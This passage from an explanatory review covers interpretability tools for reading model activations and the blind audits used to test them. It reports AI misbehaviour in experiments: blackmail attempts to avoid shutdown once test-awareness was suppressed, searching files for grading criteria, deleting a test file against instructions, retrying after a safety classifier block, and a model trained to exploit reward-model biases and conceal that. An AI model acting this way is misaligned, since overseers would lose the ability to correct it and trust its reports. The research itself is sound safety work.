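The steering strength, α, is the length of the change divided by the length of the activation. At an α of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the couplet, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some couplets were garbled, with endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction isn't accurate enough.

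The edit also put the word "mouse" into the text, so the steering may have made "mouse" more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. Since the edit didn't change the words for odd and even, it seems to have changed how the model represented the rule. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

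Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that affects the output. They are weaker evidence that the rest of the explanation was correct, because a "mouse instead of rabbit" direction from some other text about rabbits and mice might steer the couplet just as well.

### False statements

The explanations often contain false claims. One explanation of the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 system on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract every claim that could be checked against the text. Haiku then judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was.

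Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, one claim correctly identified the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty, but another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were near misses of this kind. True claims were also more likely than false ones to appear in the explanations for several of the last ten tokens of each text.

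Both patterns make sense if the activation holds the general subject and the verbalizer fills in the rest. Guessed details are likely to differ each time, whereas information in the activation should keep reappearing. However, repetition doesn't prove that the information is there, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer reads them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

A third check is to delete a claim from an explanation and measure how much worse the reconstructor does. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

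Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained directly against the errors. For the last 50 steps of training, they had a language model reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which can avoid the penalty for false claims.

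All of this concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. There is nothing to check a claim that the model is planning a rhyme or hiding an error against, because finding out what the model represents was the reason for using the method. The error rate for such claims could easily be higher than for claims about the input. The warm start may contribute to this, because it trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses about what a language model is "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

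Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a library's shelf mark leads to the right book without describing it. A closely related system that Chalnev developed independently provides some evidence for this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the system could convert activations to text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

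When researchers have no ground truth to check explanations against, they can change the model's situation and see whether the explanations change as they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to study evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any of those explanations clearly referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. Only two of 50 real coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

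Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations the researchers tried. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering the other way lowered it. The steering result is more useful because realistic prompts also contain less of the wording of a test, so a verbalizer that only described the prompt's style might show the same drop. These checks support comparisons between conditions, but they don't establish that a score of 20% means a fifth of the model's responses involved a belief that it was being tested.

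### Content is not dependence

Even a completely accurate explanation would have the same limit as a probe, because it would show what an activation contains but not what the output depends on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a paper on making such explanations verifiable, makes the same distinction. It calls a claim in an explanation "faithful" if the claim is true of the activation, and doesn't apply the term to claims about the computation that follows.

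One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests shows how much harder the second kind of claim is. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and ran the model again. If the answer changed, the mark had caused the error. A language model then read an explanation of the activation at the last square and judged whether the mark had influenced the answer.

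Anthropic had used a similar test, but asked only whether the explanations correctly reported that the squares marked right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text rather than about what the output depended on. Scores on the harder question of whether the model would have answered differently without the mark rose during the first 100 steps of training and then stopped improving. Changes to the method that helped on most other tests didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

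Longer training can even make explanations less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the explanations became worse at mentioning the techniques a model could be using to solve a mathematics problem, although the reconstructions kept improving. Describing a step that makes up little of the activation adds little to the reward, so training may replace that description with one that covers more of the activation but is less relevant to the answer.

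### Swapping the words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a cruder description that is much easier to intervene on. Their Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of single tokens. For each layer ℓ, they compute how a small change in the activation at one position affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

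J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t.

The matrix J_ℓ converts an activation from layer ℓ into the form that the last layer uses, and the model's output matrix then gives every token a score. A high score means that the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token at some point, though not necessarily in this context. The method doesn't use a second language model, which could invent details, and reading an activation takes little more computation than a matrix multiplication.

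Each token has its own direction at each layer, so researchers can swap two concepts within an activation. If the activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" isn't in the prompt, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 50 prompts with a similar unspoken intermediate step, a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

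The spider direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers directly. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

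Their clearest result on content and dependence comes from an experiment with a Spanish passage. They gave the model four kinds of task and, in each, swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | "Spanish" readable in the lens | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | The answer becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Gabriel García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
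| Continue the passage | Yes | None: the model goes on in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | None: the model still detects an inserted French sentence |

The same pattern held across eight passages. An explanation that mentioned Spanish would have been true in all four tasks, but the swap changed the output in only two. An analyst could not have told from the explanation which two.

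Conversely, a concept can shape the output without appearing in the readout. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, yet no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

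Interventions also show that evaluation awareness can affect what a model does. In a simulated scenario where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words from Sonnet 4.5, the share of responses stating that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Even without these directions, the model still refused in more than nine runs out of ten.

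In another test, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output, as in the arithmetic case, but no comparable intervention backs up the lens's readings there. The lens showed "hiding" as the model called the tool, before the wrong result had come back, and "secret" just after. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which presented tool calls as private. "Secret" may have the same source, so neither word is good evidence that the model intended to deceive.

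The lens can name only single-token concepts, so it splits "prompt injection" into two words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. These limits affect what a failed swap proves. Swaps of countries usually worked, but swaps of number words often failed, perhaps because the model computes with numbers in a form that doesn't match the words for them. Likewise, the model that kept writing in Spanish was clearly using information about the language. The swap shows that it didn't need that information in the form the lens can read.

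## Naming features and presenting them to analysts

A verbalizer has to write a new explanation for every activation. A dictionary feature, by contrast, keeps the same direction wherever it fires, so researchers can label it once and reuse the label whenever the feature appears in a ranking or a graph. The label is usually a short phrase, and an analyst with hundreds of features to review may read little else. A wrong label can therefore lead the analyst to a wrong conclusion even when the attribution and the ablation were accurate.

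### How a language model writes a label

The usual procedure goes back to Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to autoencoder features, with published code. Paulo and colleagues run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. They then pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, mark the tokens on which it is active, and note how active it is. A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describes what the marked tokens have in common.

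One feature fired in excerpts containing "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression". Llama labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position". Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't score much higher than Llama's, and both were about as good as labels written by a person. This suggests that the choice of excerpts now limits label quality more than the choice of who writes the labels.

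Some features don't fire often enough to provide good excerpts. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired. An analyst looking for unusual behaviour may care most about features that rarely fire on ordinary web text, but these have the least evidence behind their labels. Short excerpts also make it hard to label a feature that depends on something several paragraphs back.

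### Scoring a label

Researchers check a label by testing whether it is enough to predict the feature's activity. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, a language model reads the label and a text and predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activities. Suppose a feature has an activity of 8 on the third of four tokens and zero elsewhere. A prediction of 10 on the third token and zero elsewhere gives a correlation of 1, but putting the 10 on the second token instead gives −0.33.

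Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the language model predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it is given an excerpt with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens the feature fires on. The table gives the cost of scoring with Llama 3.1 70B on 100 excerpts per feature, and the rank correlation between the scores and people's ratings of the same labels.

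| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

The human ratings covered only 81 labels, so the differences between the correlations could easily be due to chance. The differences in cost matter much more. Even detection costs far more than writing the labels, which costs about $20 per 100,000.

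Scoring a label with both detection and fuzzing can show what is wrong with it. If the label names the right word but leaves out the context the feature needs to activate, the scoring model can do well on fuzzing, where it only has to recognise the word. It will do worse on detection, because the same word also appears in excerpts where the feature is inactive.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a label can get a high score because the scoring model is good at guessing patterns, not because the label is good. A high score also doesn't show that the feature is a natural unit of the network. Korznikov and colleagues found that descriptions predicted feature activity almost as well for a dictionary with nearly random directions as for a trained one.

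### Too broad or too narrow

Suppose a feature fires on words that mean going back, as the feature above seems to. A researcher scores three possible labels on 100 excerpts where the feature is active, from weakly to strongly, and 100 where it is inactive. The numbers are invented.

| Label | Active excerpts recognised | Inactive excerpts rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "return" | 40 | 99 | 69.5% |
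| Verbs and prepositions of movement | 95 | 60 | 77.5% |
| Words for going back or reversing | 85 | 97 | 91% |

The label "the word 'return'" is too narrow. A language model could easily write it if it saw only the excerpts with the highest activity and they all contained that word. If the researcher then scored the label on the same kind of excerpt, it would look nearly perfect. Paulo and colleagues found that their own labels based on the strongest excerpts were concise and rarely matched text where the feature was inactive, but missed much of its weaker activity.

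Drawing excerpts from the whole range of activity helps with this, but it can make the label too broad, because the label has to cover them all. Paulo and colleagues print the labels and scores of a few randomly chosen features. The label for one feature in the network's first layer is "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which describes nearly every noun. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5. A narrower label, for feminine pronouns and other words indicating a woman, scored 0.95 and 0.88.

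Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts also make labels look more precise than they are. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, which is at most 100 in a million excerpts. The best label in the table would pick out 85 of those 100, along with about 30,000 excerpts in which the feature is inactive. So an analyst can't assume that the feature is active whenever a text mentions going back.

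### What labels drawn from inputs miss

Even a label that perfectly predicts when a feature is active may not describe the feature's effect on the output, which an analyst needs to know to explain a decision. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. They saw no simple pattern in the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on the word "on" and on certain verbs. Its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". The label "the word 'on'" would make it look like a minor grammatical feature with no obvious effect on the text that follows.

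To score a label against a feature's effects, Paulo and colleagues steer the model with the feature and give the resulting text to a language model. They measure how much more likely the label z seems after reading steered text than after reading ordinary text:

S = the average of log p(z | steered text) − the average of log p(z | ordinary text).

If the label has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.01 after the ordinary text, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Very strong steering can force the model to repeat a single word, which makes its effect too easy to describe, so the researchers compare features only at equal steering strengths. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one. Features with poor fuzzing scores had slightly better intervention scores on average, so some features that seem meaningless when judged by the inputs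 that activate them have effects that are easy to name.

Tests based on inputs may also underrate neurons relative to learned features. On such tests, Paulo and colleagues' labels for neurons did much worse than their labels for autoencoder features. But Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" in texts about both software and scripture. A label for this neuron would score badly on a test based on inputs, even though the neuron's effect is very simple.

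*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used steering to test existing labelling pipelines and found that their labels failed to capture what features do to the output. The paper suggests two ways to base labels on these effects. One is to activate the feature artificially and list the tokens that become more likely. The other is to multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for each token without running the model. If a feature's direction is (1, 2) and the output matrix has the row (0.5, 1) for "cold" and (1, −1) for "warm", the scores are 2.5 and −1, so the feature promotes "cold".

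Labels from these methods described a feature's effects on the model's output better than labels based on inputs did. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both input and output tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used a feature's promoted tokens to find texts that activate it, including for some features researchers had thought never fire.

#### Reading the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use neither example texts nor a labelling model. They score every token against a feature's encoder weights to see which tokens should activate the feature, and against its decoder direction to see which tokens the feature should promote. They count a feature as having a clear meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if a few tokens score far above the rest. Judged by the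 tokens they promote, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B qualified. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. These shares depend partly on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one layer would pass each criterion.

They checked the effect by ablating 100 qualifying features per layer, each on the text that activates it most. In 88 to 100% of cases, the logit of the feature's top token changed more than it did when they ablated another feature with a direction of the same length. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since a feature that points towards a token in the output matrix should affect that token. Still, it shows that the later layers usually don't cancel the effect.

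Most features in the Gemma models failed the criteria, and a list of tokens may be the wrong kind of label for some of them. Liu and Deng also used the weights to find features that influence which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. Ablating those that affect a position's query changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a comparable feature, depending on the model and layer. A feature like this could determine which name the model copies from a text without itself promoting any name.

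#### Using the circuit

WeightLens, one of two labelling tools that Golimblevskaia and colleagues built for transcoders, also starts from the weights, but it then runs each candidate token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. It labelled 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The features it can't label depend on context, and ordinary labels for these tend to be poor too.

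CircuitLens is meant for those features. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to a feature's activity through the attention heads, then hides the rest of the text from the labelling model. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fired on words with no apparent pattern. Tracing highlighted preceding words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", and earlier mentions of the same thing, so the feature apparently responds to things the text has already introduced. CircuitLens can also mark which of the next 15 tokens the feature influenced, which is how the researchers discovered the "based on" effect. This output analysis takes a forward and a backward pass for every generated token, so it needs much more compute than reading the weights.

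None of the labels Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested, including those from existing methods, predicted the effects of steering well. They attribute this to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely changes the output much when other features have similar effects. Steering with a feature can therefore have no visible effect even when the description of what it adds is accurate.

### Feature pages and graphs

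Neuronpedia has public pages for features from many open models. A typical page shows the automatic label, the tokens the feature promotes most, and the texts in which it was most active, with coloured highlights where it fired. The analyst can compare the texts and tokens with the label. A mismatch between the texts and the tokens may indicate a feature like the one for "based on".

The promoted tokens can be ambiguous too. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng's list includes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". The topic is clear, but the list doesn't show whether the feature would make the model more or less trusting. A ranked list also omits the size of the effect. A feature that raises its top token's logit by 0.05 can have as coherent a list as one that raises it by 5.

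For attribution graphs, analysts can use the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which includes the interface that Anthropic used for its own graphs. Clicking on a node lets the analyst read about the feature and edit its label. The analyst can pin important nodes to a separate pane, where they form a small graph next to the full one. Holding down a key while clicking merges several nodes into a supernode with its own label, such as "Texas". Analysts can also do all of this on Neuronpedia without installing anything. For Gemma-2-2B, they can steer with the pinned nodes there to test an interpretation right after forming it.

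### Merging nodes automatically

Merging features by hand is slow and depends on the analyst's judgement about which differences matter, as with the Texas law feature in the Dallas graph. One way to automate it is to test each feature on short probe sentences. A language model lists the concepts in the original prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and writes a sentence for each, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". A program then finds the token on which each feature is most active. It puts features that consistently peak on "Texas" into one group, and features that peak on "is" just before "Austin" into a "say Austin" group.

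In an early trial on Gemma-2-2B, this reduced 39 features from the Dallas graph to 13 groups, several of which resembled the groups that Lindsey and colleagues made by hand. But the method groups features by when they fire, and in the same trial a feature's activity had almost no correlation with its influence on the answer. Two features that peak on "Texas" could push the answer in opposite directions, and merging them would hide the conflict. The concepts also have to come from the prompt, so a feature for an unexpected concept wouldn't get a suitable probe. With a French prompt and English probes, the program found no valid groups.

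Grouping by cause would be closer to what a circuit is supposed to represent. CircuitLens does something like this for the excerpts that activate a single feature. It lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed in each excerpt, then measures the overlap between two lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If one excerpt depends on A, B and C and another on B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Excerpts with enough overlap form a cluster, which gets its own description. Features in layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B had 4.5 clusters on average, so a single short label would probably leave out a good deal.

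Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest clustering whole features in a similar way but leave this for future work. Feldhus and Kopf consider it an open problem to describe arbitrary circuits automatically. An analyst who uses automatic groups should at least steer each group as a unit and check that its members push the output in the same direction.

### Reviewing transcripts at Anthropic

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features to search transcripts of the training tasks for worrying behaviour. The researchers started with concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline produced pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts, which the researchers used to find matching features in a sparse autoencoder. They also added features that had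 stood out in individual transcripts.

The researchers regularly sampled new transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activity in each one. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was higher than on about 99% of the transcripts in a calibration set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people read the worst ones.

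In one of the transcripts found this way, the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found some containing the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired during the search. The left side of Anthropic's display shows the relevant part of the transcript. The right side shows the feature's label, the texts that activate it most, and the tokens it promotes.

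The search is visible in the transcript, so the feature was useful mainly for finding this transcript among the others. A label that is right fairly often is good enough for that. Concluding that the model was trying to manipulate anyone would require much stronger evidence for the label, since a system looking for a clearer description of its task might run the same search. The review also selects features by activity rather than attribution, and Anthropic reports no ablation or steering for this episode, so it isn't clear whether the feature contributed to the search or only responded to it.

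Only parts of the process are unsupervised. The autoencoder learned its features without labels, and once the researchers had chosen which to monitor, the percentile rule needed no examples of bad behaviour. The clustering also seems to have needed no labelled transcripts. But people chose the concepts and decided what counted as uninteresting or concerning. The review can therefore find episodes nobody expected, but only if they involve one of the chosen concepts.

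A percentile threshold is also relative, so if new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them whether or not anything is wrong. If 50 features fired independently, they would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of all transcripts, which helps explain why the researchers needed clustering before anyone started reading. Real features overlap, so the true share would be lower. If the unwanted behaviour were already common in the calibration set, the threshold would be higher and the review would miss many cases. Long transcripts are more likely to be flagged because they give a feature more chances to reach a high value.

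The review can't flag a concept that the dictionary lacks. In a separate case, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. Natural language explanations of its activations referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. Anthropic found a feature for self-aware rule breaking but none for awareness of a grader, and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned one. The published episodes show that the review can work, but Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts it flagged or what share turned out to be concerning, so we can't tell how often it works.

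### How presentation shapes judgement

There is little direct evidence on how these displays affect their users. Feldhus and Kopf report that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related areas of language research. They suggest that it is expensive and often ambiguous, and that researchers have mostly built explanations for experts like themselves. In most of the human evaluations they list, people rate labels for qualities such as accuracy and readability. A good rating doesn't show that a label helps an analyst reach the right conclusion about a model's decision. The concerns below therefore rest more on how the displays work than on measured errors.

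An analyst who sees a feature's label first may anchor on it, meaning they stick too closely to that first piece of information. In another episode from Anthropic's review, a bug had left the model without a tool it needed for a coding task. As the model considered a different way to finish, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic accepted the solution as valid, but worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally wrong to break. The same activity would have been much less alarming if the label had been "apologising for a mistake". An analyst could guard against anchoring by reading the texts that activate the feature and writing their own label before seeing the automatic one.

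A second source of evidence can also change how analysts interpret a feature's label. In one case, a safety classifier blocked part of a script, and features related to secrecy and evasion fired while the model planned another attempt. An analyst who saw only those labels might conclude that the model knew it was doing something wrong. But the natural language explanations indicated that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the attempt to get around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. The explanations can be wrong too, so this doesn't settle what the model represented, but it does show that the labels alone allowed more than one interpretation.

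The choice of examples also matters. A feature page that shows only the texts on which the feature is strongest has the same weakness as a label drawn from them, and if the labelling model saw those texts, their agreement with the label is hardly an independent check. Anthropic's three episodes were also selected from many, and readers could better judge how reliable the features are from a random sample of flagged transcripts.

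Cut-offs make feature splitting more of a problem, because pruning can remove all the features that a single concept was split into. By default, *circuit-tracer* uses the same node cut-off as Ameisen and colleagues, keeping the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence. Suppose eight features have 10% of the influence each, and another 40 features, all for the same concept, have 0.5% each. The graph will show the eight and drop the 40, although the 40 together account for 20%, twice as much as any node shown. Merging the nodes before pruning would avoid this, but analysts usually merge only the nodes that remain.

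Finally, a clean display can make an explanation seem more certain than it is. Paulo and colleagues print the detection and fuzzing scores next to each of their sample labels to warn readers not to rely on the label that covers nearly every noun. A graph needs a similar warning about what it leaves out, especially once the analyst has pinned a few nodes. Neuronpedia can recalculate the replacement score for the pinned nodes alone, counting every unpinned feature as error. In the trial of automatic grouping, the score for the Dallas prompt fell from 0.72 for the full graph to 0.57 for the pinned one. This means 43% of the influence comes from something the pinned graph doesn't show, even though it looks like a complete route from Dallas to Austin.

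## Audits in which the right answer was known

An analyst who misreads a feature page or a pinned graph usually can't discover the mistake, because nobody knows the true cause of the model's behaviour. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a particular shortcut or objective, then checking whether analysts who don't know what it is can find it. This tests the analysts as well as the tools, since an audit can fail because the dictionary lacks the right feature or because an analyst sees the feature and draws the wrong conclusion.

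### A shortcut in a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses. The classifier was built on the small language model Pythia-70M and saw only male professors and female nurses in training. Gender predicted the right answer perfectly in this data, so the classifier could learn either distinction. When they tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

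Their method, SHIFT, uses attribution to find the features that contribute to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and it found 67. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most and looked at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and ablated all 55. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in percent. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

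| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| After removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| After removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

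Guessing would match gender 50% of the time, so removing the features nearly eliminated the shortcut. The classifier did not return to relying on gender even after it was retrained on the original, biased biographies. SHIFT uses the researchers' own judgement to choose features and doesn't need labels from the balanced set, but it worked at least as well as choosing features with those labels.

They gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. This comparison probably has the flaw that Arora and colleagues later identified, since it appears to have used the outputs of whole modules.

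The experiment wasn't blind, because the people judging the features had built the shortcut themselves and knew to look for gender. Deciding whether a feature relates to someone's profession is also much easier than working out an unfamiliar model's objective.

### The hidden-objective audit

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) reported a blind test on a much larger model. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. (A reward model is a system that scores a language model's answers during training.) According to the research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), they first used synthetic documents to teach the model about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit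 47 of these biases, and it also exploited the other five without being trained to. They also trained it to conceal the objective when asked about it.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts through an ordinary interface.

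| Access | Teams | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and a sparse autoencoder | 2 | Both |
| Weights and training data, no autoencoder | 1 | Yes |
| Prompts only | 1 | No |

The two teams with an autoencoder quickly found features related to reward-model bias. The team without one succeeded by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The team began the reply with a private scratchpad, written as if the model were reminding itself what not to mention.

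The features were therefore useful but not necessary. The game can't show how much they helped, because both teams that had them also had the training data. With so few teams, differences in skill could also easily matter as much as differences in access. Samuel Marks, one of the lead authors, told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on audits like this.

Afterwards the researchers compared eight techniques, knowing the answer. Analysing the training data and inspecting autoencoder features worked best, but keyword searches of the data worked only if the analyst knew what to search for. Features have an advantage here because they can link behaviours that seem unrelated. Testing the model might reveal that it adds chocolate to recipes and names Python variables in an unusual style, without showing any connection between the two. A feature for reward-model bias that is active in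 both cases suggests the connection. Some reward-model bias features were active even on innocuous questions.

### Repeating the audit with AI agents

Human auditors can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same planted model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and inspect its features. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and used another process to combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

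If the runs were independent, at least one of four would succeed 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43% of the time, so with many runs one might expect a rate well above 42%. Either the agents often fail for the same reasons, or the combining step doesn't always select the right answer. Bricken and colleagues also warn that they developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it may do worse elsewhere.

They found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning, but the two may overlap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the earlier result as showing that agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the planted model's own training data, including the documents about reward-model bias, but failed with one trained on text that lacked those documents. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating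 documents. An analyst auditing a model with an unknown problem would not know which documents to include in the autoencoder's training data.

#### Natural language autoencoders on the same model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set up a harder version of the test in 2026. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original audit. The auditor could win only if its report went beyond listing the model's odd habits and established that the model knew these habits were documented biases of reward models.

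| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding natural language explanations | Effect of adding sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| All stages of training | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No gain, because search alone worked well | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read explanations of the model's activations throughout the answer, some of which described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. The natural language explanations mainly helped agents connect a habit to its cause, and didn't help them find many more individual habits.

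Agents sometimes did worse when given more data. Those that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all the data. The agents seemed to assume the problem came from later training, and they mostly searched data from those stages when they had it.

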